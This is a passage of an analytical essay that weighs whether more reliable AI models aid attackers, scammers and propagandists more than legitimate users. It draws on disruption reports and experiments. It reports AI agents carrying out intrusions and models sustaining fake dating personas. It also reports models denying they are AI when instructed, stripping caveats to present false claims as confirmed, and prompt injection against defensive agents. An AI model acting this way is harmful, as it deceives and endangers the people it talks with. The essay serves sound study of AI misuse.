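It is less clear how much work the operators would have saved. Anthropic doesn't say how many findings were false or how long the checking took. Some errors must have been easy to catch, since trying a login shows whether it works. The operators would have reviewed some of the output even from a flawless model, because they wanted to decide for themselves which systems to enter and which data to take.

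If the team spent half its time checking facts and half on such decisions, a model that never invented findings would let the team handle twice as many targets. If checking took only a tenth of its time, the team could handle 11% more.

The errors don't appear to have exposed the group either. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection. It also doesn't blame the model's errors for the failed intrusions, which may have run into good defenses or ended when the company banned the accounts. The group could tolerate many false findings as long as people caught them before acting on them, but an intruder who would be detected after a single wrong step needs a far more reliable model.

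### From preparing attacks to working inside networks

One campaign can't show whether attackers in general are moving toward work that needs a reliable model. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account holder's actions to a standard catalog of attackers' techniques and scored each account's risk from 0 to 100.

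Most of the activity was preparation. About 67% of the account holders used the model to develop malware, while only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a network they had already entered. We would expect this gap if errors were holding attackers back, because they can test malware on their own computers and fix it before anyone else sees it, but a mistake on a victim's network may set off an alarm. The gap could also exist because many attackers never get inside a network, and those who do may prefer tools they already know.

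The mix changed somewhat between the first and second halves of the year.

| Use of the model | Change in frequency |
|---|---|
| Developing malware and other tools | −12% |
| Phishing | −8.6% |
| Finding user accounts on a victim's system | +8.9% |
| Automated theft of data | +6.2% |

Over the same period, the share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues interpret these changes as a drift toward live operations, including among people with low or moderate skill.

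The evidence for a drift is modest. Guru and colleagues call the change in techniques "subtle", and preparation still dominated in the second half. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk scores. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably overrepresents people who did more with the model.

The comparison with the espionage group is more informative. That group received the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in having the model carry out many stages of an attack in sequence, a kind of task that gains most from a lower error rate per step. If attackers are moving toward such tasks, each improvement in reliability will help them more than it did when they mainly wanted phishing emails.

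The study doesn't establish that fewer errors caused the change. It didn't measure errors, and models became more capable in other ways during the same year.

### Operators who built their own checks

The September 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. AI directly carried out or orchestrated most of the cyber operations, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Some operations ran for hours or days with little human input.

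Several operations did a lot of damage. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole login tokens for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. A Russian espionage operation stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. A French-speaking activist working alone targeted 42 organizations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. That is a higher success rate than the 2025 espionage group's, but political parties and small media outlets are probably easier targets than large technology companies.

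Anthropic doesn't mention the model inventing or overstating findings in any of these operations, although it had described that obstacle ten months earlier. The operators evidently still expected mistakes. One criminal group's software re-tested each apparent way into a network before recording it. The activist had AI agents vet findings that came from different models. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates confirmed software flaws in its own lab, and the ShinyHunters affiliates tested stolen logins before using or selling them. Anthropic also says people remained heavily involved in reviewing results.

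Software was therefore doing some of the checking that the 2025 operators had to do themselves. Failed attempts also cost some of these operators almost nothing, because they used stolen access to the model, and the Anthropic customers they stole it from paid the bill.

The report does not mention errors, for which there are two possible explanations. The models may have made fewer mistakes, in which case better reliability helped attackers work without supervision, as the rival claim predicts. Or they may still have made mistakes that automatic checks caught, in which case attackers managed without better reliability. Both explanations may be partly right, and Anthropic gives no error rates that would settle the matter. Either way, if hallucination kept attackers from running largely autonomous operations, it did not do so for long.

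Anthropic says that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, which suggests that autonomy also matters less to the severity of an attack than one might expect. In its view, autonomy mainly lowers the cost of an attack (*c* in the break-even formula) and leaves the potential payoff (*G*) about the same, so targets that were once too marginal become worth attacking. A more reliable model would lower *c* further by reducing the remaining human work, so the extra victims would mostly be organizations that nobody previously thought worth attacking.

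None of these operators used Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which have tighter safeguards. Another user, a researcher, was planning bird-flu experiments that could have produced a more dangerous virus. The safeguards also confined this researcher to two of the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged their help to be mainly clerical. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher meant harm. The case illustrates that a developer can make its best model more reliable without giving everyone the full improvement, as long as the safeguards hold.

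### Operators who could not easily check

In two of the other cases in the September report, the operator had no quick and easy way to check whether a result was right.

A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to develop a guided rocket, with one copy of the model reviewing code that another had written. A field test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude to work out why. Anthropic doesn't give the cause, which may have had nothing to do with the software. A failed launch uses up a rocket and perhaps months of work. If the code was to blame, the group would have valued a more reliable model as much as a legitimate user, such as a hospital, would.

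In another case, an operator whose work matched the priorities of Chinese state security tried to recruit people in Syria to inform on Uyghur fighters there. The operator knew no Arabic. Claude drafted the messages in the local dialect and translated the replies in real time. Since the operator couldn't tell whether a message sounded natural, they asked Claude to play an Arabic-speaking expert and review the wording.

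That is a weak check, because a model that gets a phrase wrong may well approve the same phrase on review. A strange message could have permanently scared off a contact. This operator depended on the model's reliability about as much as a patient who asks it for medical advice at home. Anthropic describes the outreach as credible, so the model was apparently good enough, but Anthropic doesn't say in the report whether anyone agreed to inform.

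Both operators are more like the pharmacist than the mass mailer. Such operators may be rare, but these two were trying to build a missile and run spies, so even a few like them would count heavily in any comparison of harm.

### Fraud

*Loose-lipped neural networks and lazy scammers*, published on the security company Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, collects phishing pages on which scammers left a model's mistakes. Fake pages for cryptocurrency services contained apologies for being unable to write an article, complaints about a character limit, and variations on "As an AI language model". A page aimed at users of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase carried the warning "This content is entirely hypothetical".

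Presumably nobody read these pages before they went online because the scammers didn't think it was worth the time. Securelist gives no figure for how many potential victims the slips put off. Some slips were in places that visitors rarely see, such as the page summary supplied to search engines. The slips hurt the scammers mainly by helping defenders, who could tell that a scammer had used a model and roughly when.

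The pages would be harder to detect if the model never made such slips, or if scammers used a program to delete the telltale phrases. Securelist points out that scammers can easily replace these phrases automatically. The examples are also old, with stated knowledge cutoffs ranging from September 2021 to January 2023. Because the slips make such pages easy to find, the collection can't show how often scammers made them.

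Many of the slips were refusals or honest caveats, which a legitimate user might want. If a model were trained to admit its limits more readily, a scammer who published its output unread would publish more of these sentences. In this way, better abstention could slightly hurt malicious users while helping legitimate ones.

More organized scammers seem to care about mistakes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions a criminal network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its work "more efficient and error-free". Networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation and translation, according to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025). People who run scams in a foreign language make many errors without AI, so even an imperfect model can help them make fewer.

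By 2026, models were reliable enough for more demanding deception. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human, and charged users to keep chatting. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per person.

The model stayed in character in effectively all of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, even when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Schneier and Raghavan's scammer needs this kind of reliability, and the studio already had it. The model couldn't appear on live video calls, so the studio hired people for that and mixed their profiles with the AI ones, at about one real person to three personas. A weaker model suggested three replies at a time to these workers, who tapped the one they liked, so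 a bad suggestion delayed them only briefly.

The studio's software also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a machine. Anthropic doesn't say how many did or what made them suspicious, so the studio may still have lost some customers because of errors. But a model that almost never breaks character has little room to improve there. The bigger gain came earlier, when models first became consistent enough to hold thousands of conversations without supervision. Scammers in 2026 may need little more reliability partly because they have already benefited from several years of improvement.

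However, the paid chats in the two-week sample were easier to run than a months-long scam that ends in a large bank transfer. The studio earned money from every message, but a romance scammer gets nothing if the victim becomes suspicious just before paying. The case therefore doesn't show whether models can yet run the longer scam alone.

### Propaganda and surveillance

Most of the influence operations in the September report lacked an audience, which a more reliable model could not have provided. One operation, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites, but most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little visible engagement. The operators with the widest reach worked with state media, which already had readers and listeners. In the Russian operations, professional editors already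 ran the newsrooms, and Claude took over part of their work.

These operators had little use for truthfulness. In one case tied to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, which a journalist would have valued, but the operator told it to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed. In Malaysia, a firm selling election manipulation produced allegations against named people even though the model's research found nothing to support them. A person in Bangladesh who generated at least 300 false stories wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

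Consistency mattered more to a group aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition movement. The group had Claude impersonate a real activist in live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not notice the impersonation. A single out-of-character remark could have exposed it. The group also had correctors and managers review its content, though they may have been checking for political deviations as much as for errors.

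The highest-rated influence operation that OpenAI has disrupted relied less on AI for its public output. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. The Russians set up a fake research center and hired local people who apparently didn't know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the center published was these employees' own research.

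The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. A more accurate model might have improved the reports but would have changed little of what the public read.

Surveillance is different because the operator wants true information but doesn't suffer much when it is false. Anthropic found that a single office in a Chinese religious affairs unit used AI to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had once taken many teams of analysts. An Iranian unit analyzed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. Anthropic reports no accuracy figures for either.

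If a model misreads someone's posts, an agency looking for dissidents wastes a little effort, while the person may face questioning or close monitoring. A Chinese operator linked to the security services obtained a document from Claude that named ten private citizens for such questioning or monitoring. A more accurate model would wrongly identify fewer people, but it would also find more dissidents.

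## Experiments on fraud, persuasion and biological work

Unlike case reports, experiments can compare people who use or encounter a model with people who don't. Researchers can't run real frauds or build real weapons, so they use substitute tasks, such as persuading someone to install a harmless app.

### A week of texting

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether a model could do the slow, friendly part of a romance scam. Each of 22 volunteers, mostly from university circles, texted two partners for seven days, believing both were people. One was a person the researchers had trained for six hours in tactics from real scam playbooks. The other was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install an app.

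The model persuaded 46% of the volunteers (ten people), while the human partners persuaded 18% (four people). Volunteers also trusted the model more, with average trust scores of 3.78 for the model and 3.31 for the human partners on a five-point scale (Greenberg, 2026, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*). A gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007).

The difference in installations is less certain. The same 22 people received both requests, and under an exact test for paired answers, the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the model's. The two partners also recommended different apps. Six hours of training didn't make the human partner a professional, although Greenberg describes the partner as an expert in romance scams.

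Gressel and colleagues observed the effects of the model's mistakes, though they didn't measure its accuracy. The agent sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself a second time, and volunteers readily accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today". Those who became suspicious usually did so because their partner seemed to know too much. The researchers had deliberately used software to add small typos and delays, because flawless instant replies would have given the agent away.

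A scammer can therefore get away with such lapses for a week, but the trial was too short to show whether a model can keep up a false identity for months.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built their trust. Senior staff then took over to extract the money, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work. The scam therefore tolerates errors during the long first stage but not during the short final one. Insiders said cost was the main barrier to automating the long stage, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. Removing that barrier would require cheaper models rather than more accurate ones.

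A model that admitted to being an AI would have hindered the scam far more than one that got more facts right. When Gressel and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the scam agent's instructions and asked whether they were AI, none admitted it. Greenberg reports newer tests in which Claude Opus 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 admitted it when a user called the deception unethical, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Claude never admitted it when a user simply asked whether it was a bot. A model can be accurate about everything else and still lie about being an AI when instructed to, so developers would have to train this kind of honesty separately.

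### Phishing with and without corrections

An earlier fraud experiment included a group that comes close to isolating the effect of reliability. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 101 people to receive one of four kinds of phishing email. For two of the groups, an AI agent searched the web for information about each recipient and wrote a personalized email. In one of these groups, a human could correct the agent's work before the email was sent.

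| Source of the email | Recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI | 54% |
| AI, with human corrections | 56% |

AI-written emails drew as many clicks as the experts' email and four and a half times as many as ordinary spam. The researchers also checked the information the AI agent had gathered on its targets. The agent found accurate and useful information for about 88% of targets and little of use for about 8%, and it profiled the wrong person in 4% of cases.

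The last two rows compare the same system with and without human reviewers fixing its errors. The reviewers corrected the research for 8% of emails and the wording of 48%, usually by changing a word or two. Judging from the click rates, 14 people clicked in each group. With only about 25 people per group, the result is compatible with corrections having any effect from lowering the click rate by 25 percentage points to raising it by 29. The reviewers also had few serious errors to correct, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a much less reliable model would have done.

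Fraudsters had gained from better reliability by then. Heiding and colleagues compared emails their AI agent wrote in 2024 with AI-written emails from 2023. Three quarters of the 2023 emails had needed changes to be credible or relevant to the recipient, but none of the 2024 emails did. In several 2023 studies, AI emails had matched those of experts only with human help. The improvement let attackers do without a human reviewer, who needed about a minute to check even a flawless email. The agent researched and wrote each email for about four cents.

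In a later study, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of the volunteers (11%) clicked a link. This shows that AI-written phishing deceives some older people, but not that the AI made the phishing more effective, because the researchers didn't send any human-written emails for comparison. They also didn't measure the emails' accuracy. Clicking a link also doesn't necessarily lead to losing money. One of the 12, an 85-year-old retired physician, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

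### Do truthful models persuade less?

The available experiments suggest that truthful and untruthful models are about equally persuasive, so training models to be truthful may not hinder covert influence.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them toward an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers compared changes in opinion with those in a control group. They also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% as accurate.

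Their best-known finding is that methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most effective prompt, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be persuasive. But under the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

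The table shows how four other changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| A second model picks the reply most likely to persuade | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Further training on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (may be chance) | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use made-up information | −0.7 (may be chance) | −2.5 |

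The first two rows fit the finding, but the last two rows and the results on model size don't. Among open models that the researchers trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so greater persuasiveness doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Models appear to persuade by making many claims, and the methods that led them to make more claims also led them to make more false ones.

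The last two rows come nearest to changing truthfulness alone, and neither changed persuasion detectably. But they changed accuracy too little to show whether truthfulness affects persuasion. In a conversation with 20 claims, the instruction to make things up would have turned only about half a claim from true to false. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each extra claim moves opinion by about 0.3 points. Even if false claims were twice as persuasive as true ones, the instruction would have added only about 0.15 points, which the experiment could not have detected.

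Newer experiments add correlational evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, and professional canvassers. The models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. In a separate test, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control group, they gave 21 pence more after talking with a model and 7 pence more after talking with a canvasser.

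The models' advantage apparently came from the volume of claims they made. A model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held models to the debaters' speed and message length, the figure fell to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practiced against AI. True and false claims predicted opinion change about equally well. Participants could barely detect falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were false hardly correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up.

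Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared.

If accuracy hardly affects persuasion, a more truthful model gives neither a charity nor a propagandist much more influence. The people it talks to still benefit because they hear fewer falsehoods. This favors the public over the propagandist, but only if the model stays truthful when its operator tells it not to. These conversations typically lasted only 9 to 14 minutes, and nobody exposed the false claims during them. A fake news site that runs for years is more likely to lose credibility when readers check its claims.

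### Novices in the laboratory

Errors probably obstruct biological misuse more than any other kind. A failed attempt can waste weeks and materials without revealing what went wrong, so a more reliable model might be dangerous here even if it added little to fraud. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026), but nobody knew whether a novice could use such answers to do the laboratory work.

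*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether LLMs help novices with laboratory biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to have either internet access alone or internet access plus the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the production of a virus.

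Of the 77 people with models, four (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have done nothing or more than doubled the success rate. People with models did get further, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

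So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the people with models and 12% of those without them to finish. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that models made novices five times as successful.

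Hong and colleagues offer several explanations for the small effect. Laboratory work takes hands-on skill that text may convey poorly, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants were novices who may have asked poor questions and failed to recognize wrong answers. The models also made mistakes. Participants with models requested laboratory materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones, partly because the models often recommended the wrong ones. In that part of the work, errors seem to have canceled out the benefit of speed.

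*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) puts more weight on model errors. It describes how SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the research institute RAND later analyzed the participants' conversations with the models. The two organizations found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that missing hands-on skill was not the only barrier. They also found that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. A few days before that paper appeared, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) had argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that lack of laboratory experience is weak protection, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills.

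If they are right, unreliable advice helped hold novices back in 2025, and that protection is shrinking. This would count heavily against the strong form of the claim. But the evidence is indirect, because nobody has given a similar group of novices better advice and counted how many more of them finish.

Models help novices much more when the work takes place entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

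Hands-on skill may explain only part of the gap between 4.16 and 1.4. The two trials also used different tasks, and a single piece of wrong advice may do more damage in a laboratory than on a written test. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so some of the models' accuracy was lost before the final answer. If novices were rejecting good advice because they couldn't tell it from bad, accurate warnings about bad advice would help them a great deal, whatever they intended to do with the answers.

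Smaller trials give mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists two earlier laboratory trials, with eight and ten participants. One found no evidence that a model helped, and the other suggested that one did but was too small to be conclusive. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model.

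Researchers have tested newer models with novices, but apparently only in planning exercises. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI developer Reflection, compares an early version of its Beam model with a rival, Kimi K3, and concludes that neither materially helped novices plan a biological weapon. The study had few participants, including one significant outlier, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models but hasn't reported any results. The laboratory findings so far therefore concern models from 2025 and are a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

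### The missing experiment

Nearly all of these trials compare a model with a person, the internet or another model. When the better model helps more, as Opus 4 did, this could be because it knows more, reasons better, writes more clearly or makes fewer mistakes. Only the corrected phishing emails and two changes in the 2025 persuasion experiments come close to varying reliability while holding ability fixed, and in each case the change or the sample was too small to reveal much.

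A better experiment would use one model throughout and alter its output before participants saw it. On tasks with known answers, researchers could prepare several versions:

- the model's own answers, errors included
- the same answers, with accurate warnings on the doubtful ones
- the same answers, with a fixed share of the errors corrected

The second version would test warnings alone, as the comparison between Flat and Split does. The third would test accuracy alone. To test consistency over a week of texting, researchers could script the lapses that Gressel's agent made by accident, so that it forgot some volunteers' names every day and always remembered the others. To test truthfulness in persuasion, they could keep the number of claims the same, vary the share that were true, and correct the false ones afterward.

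The tasks should include legitimate work and harmless stand-ins for misuse, and the payments should reflect the consequences of errors in real life. Participants checking doses might earn a little for each right answer and lose a lot for each wrong one. Those imitating a mass mailer would lose almost nothing for a failure, while those imitating an intruder would lose everything at the first mistake. Researchers could then measure how much each improvement in reliability raised earnings in each role. They could also give some participants in each role an easy way to check the model's answers, to see how far checking makes up for unreliability.

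Such an experiment would need many participants because it compares one improvement with another. Suppose about half the participants succeed, and better reliability raises success by ten percentage points more in legitimate work than in a stand-in for misuse. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 780 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,100 in total. The 2026 persuasion experiments had more than twice as many people, so researchers could run an online version for fraud and propaganda. A laboratory trial with 153 people could reliably detect only a difference of about 45 points. For biology, researchers would therefore probably have to test short, harmless tasks that hundreds of people could each finish in a day.

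## Security work: errors that hurt defenders and create openings

Computer security comes closer than any other field to a direct comparison of legitimate and malicious users, because attackers and defenders use the same models on the same tasks. Both search software for flaws and act inside company networks, where a mistake can have serious consequences. If the same errors hurt defenders more than attackers, defenders should gain more when developers remove those errors.

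### Trying again or shutting down a server

Donoso (2026) argues in *The AI Efficacy Asymmetry Problem* that hallucination favors attackers. He is an executive at Beazley Security, which defends companies' networks. He writes that an attacker does well with an AI agent that succeeds about 80% of the time. When the agent invents a weakness, the attack fails, and the attacker only has to pay for some computing to try again.

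A defender's agent watches for intrusions and may respond on its own, for example by cutting a computer off from the network. If it misreads an alert, it might cut off a domain controller, the server that checks employees' logins, and halt the company's work. Donoso expects attackers to keep their advantage as long as models hallucinate.

His 80% comes from a study of attacks, so it doesn't measure how often a defensive agent would be wrong. It may also overstate how well an attacker would do. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), the agent, ARTEMIS, competed with professionals to break into a live network. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so a noisy failure had almost no consequences for the agent. On a network whose defenders are trying to stop the intruder,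 one failed attempt can end the operation.

The break-even formula lets us compare both sides. The dollar figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the cost of each attempt.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Gain if right | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either side tests a suspected flaw on a private copy of the software | $1 | $10,000 | 0.01% |
| Defender cuts off one laptop | $300 | $3,000 | 9% |
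| Attacker runs a doubtful command on a guarded network | $200,000 | $20,000 | 91% |
| Defender cuts off a domain controller | $500,000 | $50,000 | 91% |

Attackers and defenders both have some tasks that tolerate almost any error and others that tolerate very little. Donoso compares an attacker's least harmful mistake with a defender's most harmful one. He is still partly right that errors hurt defenders more, because attackers have more choice. A criminal can avoid well-guarded networks and try another company after a failure, while a defender has to deal with whatever alerts arrive.

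### Letting the defender's AI act

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated what a company gains and loses by letting a model respond to attacks. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under the other, the system immediately cut off a user or computer if the model was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed alerts the model judged harmless, and sent the rest to a person.

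| | Person reviews every alert | Model acts when confident |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain an attack | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

The model took 16 actions a day, and two of them hit innocent targets, such as an engineer working on an incident. Donoso fears this kind of mistake. Automation also contained 15 fewer attacks, partly because the model dismissed real attacks as harmless. For many companies, containing fewer attacks would be the worse problem.

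Raising the required confidence to 95% helped only a little. The model then took 14 actions a day, and about 9% of them (1.3 a day) were wrong. A well-calibrated model would have been wrong at most 5% of the time at that threshold. The test covered only two days, so a few actions could account for the gap, but the result suggests that the model's confidence was a poor guide to when it should act.

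A model can also judge alerts well but respond to them badly. *OpenSec* (2026) points out that a model could classify 94% of alerts correctly and still try to contain 97% of them, including those it should have ignored. Attackers can exploit this overreaction by planting text in a malicious file that provokes the defender's agent into shutting down something important. This strengthens the case that reliability helps defenders, since attackers can use an unreliable defensive agent to do damage.

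However, defenders can avoid most of these disasters without a better model. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a design that blocks every irreversible action until a person approves it, and first tests each containment measure on a simulated copy of the network. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) had models from two providers draft response plans for 200 real incidents at a financial-sector security center. A simple rule-based checker removed 466 proposed actions that broke the center's approval rules, and the plans still covered as many of the human analysts' steps as before.

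If a company already has such controls, a reviewer would stop an error that could wreck a domain controller. A more reliable model would still save the reviewer time and, in the simulation, about 20 minutes per attack. Those minutes can matter because the criminals linked to ShinyHunters averaged less than an hour per victim.

Companies without security experts stand to gain more from more reliable AI. Woo (2026) observes in *Hallucinations at the Firewall* that organizations adopt AI because they lack expertise, but need the same expertise to check its output. Human approval is a weak safeguard for these companies, so a model that flags its own errors would help them a lot.

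### False bug reports

Defenders who search their own code for flaws can retry as easily as attackers can if a machine checks the results. But maintainers of open-source software often have to check other people's findings by hand, and their experience is the best real-world evidence of how hallucination hurts defenders.

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that has billions of installations. The project used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. During 2025 it received more and more reports that people had generated with AI and apparently not checked. Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) examine one of them. The function it called faulty did not exist, the crash it described did not happen, and the model had made up the debugging session that was supposed to prove it.

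A sender could produce such a report in minutes, lost nothing if it was false and might collect a reward if it was true. The maintainers had to check it either way. Spammers have similar incentives, although many of these senders probably believed the model's output. AI was already useful to careful people, and *curl Removes Bug Bounties* mentions more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. But the project couldn't keep up with the bad reports, and it ended the rewards on February 1, 2026.

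Within weeks, the reports improved. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk was no longer a problem. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability had recovered to 15% or 16%, slightly above its level before the flood of AI reports. In October, he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI and that invented ones were "practically gone".

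Ending the rewards may have helped by removing the reason to send junk. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that Stenberg mainly credits better tools, because countless other projects saw the same change. In an informal poll, developers from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, confirmed the trend. An explanation specific to one project is therefore unlikely, but we can't tell how much of the change came from reliability and how much from ability, because the newer models made up fewer flaws and also found more real ones.

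The better reports led to repairs. Engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 vulnerabilities that curl has since published, more than anyone else had found, and contributed several dozen code changes, according to Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026). In mid-November 2026, curl had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*.

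Models still make a subtler kind of error. In November, Anthropic scanned curl's code and sent the project 45 findings, all labeled as vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the problems the scanner reported as security flaws, 91% needed fixing, but only 11% were security flaws. The project had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which explains some of the difference. The completely wrong finding was the most dangerous, because the suggested fix would have introduced the flaw that the scanner had reported.

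Accurate reports also take work. Stenberg says in his slides that each report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer to assess because a maintainer can't dismiss them quickly. During one stretch in October, curl received about ten a day, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If each one took three hours, handling them would have required four people working full time. The project responded by handling minor flaws in public, and by late November volunteers were picking up issues and returning with proposed fixes, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*.

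Better models turned reports from a burden into a source of useful fixes, but the maintainers' main constraint is now acting on true reports rather than sorting out false ones. Further gains in truthfulness will help curl less than the first ones did, unless models also learn to judge severity and write fixes that maintainers can accept.

### The same flaws, found by both sides

Attackers can run these tools too. Stenberg warned in April that criminals could use them to find flaws before projects had time to make repairs. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, thinks attackers have the advantage for now. A defender must find the flaw, write a fix and persuade users to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody hasn't fixed yet. Different researchers already report the same flaws to maintainers, which suggests that attackers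 with similar tools will find many of them too.

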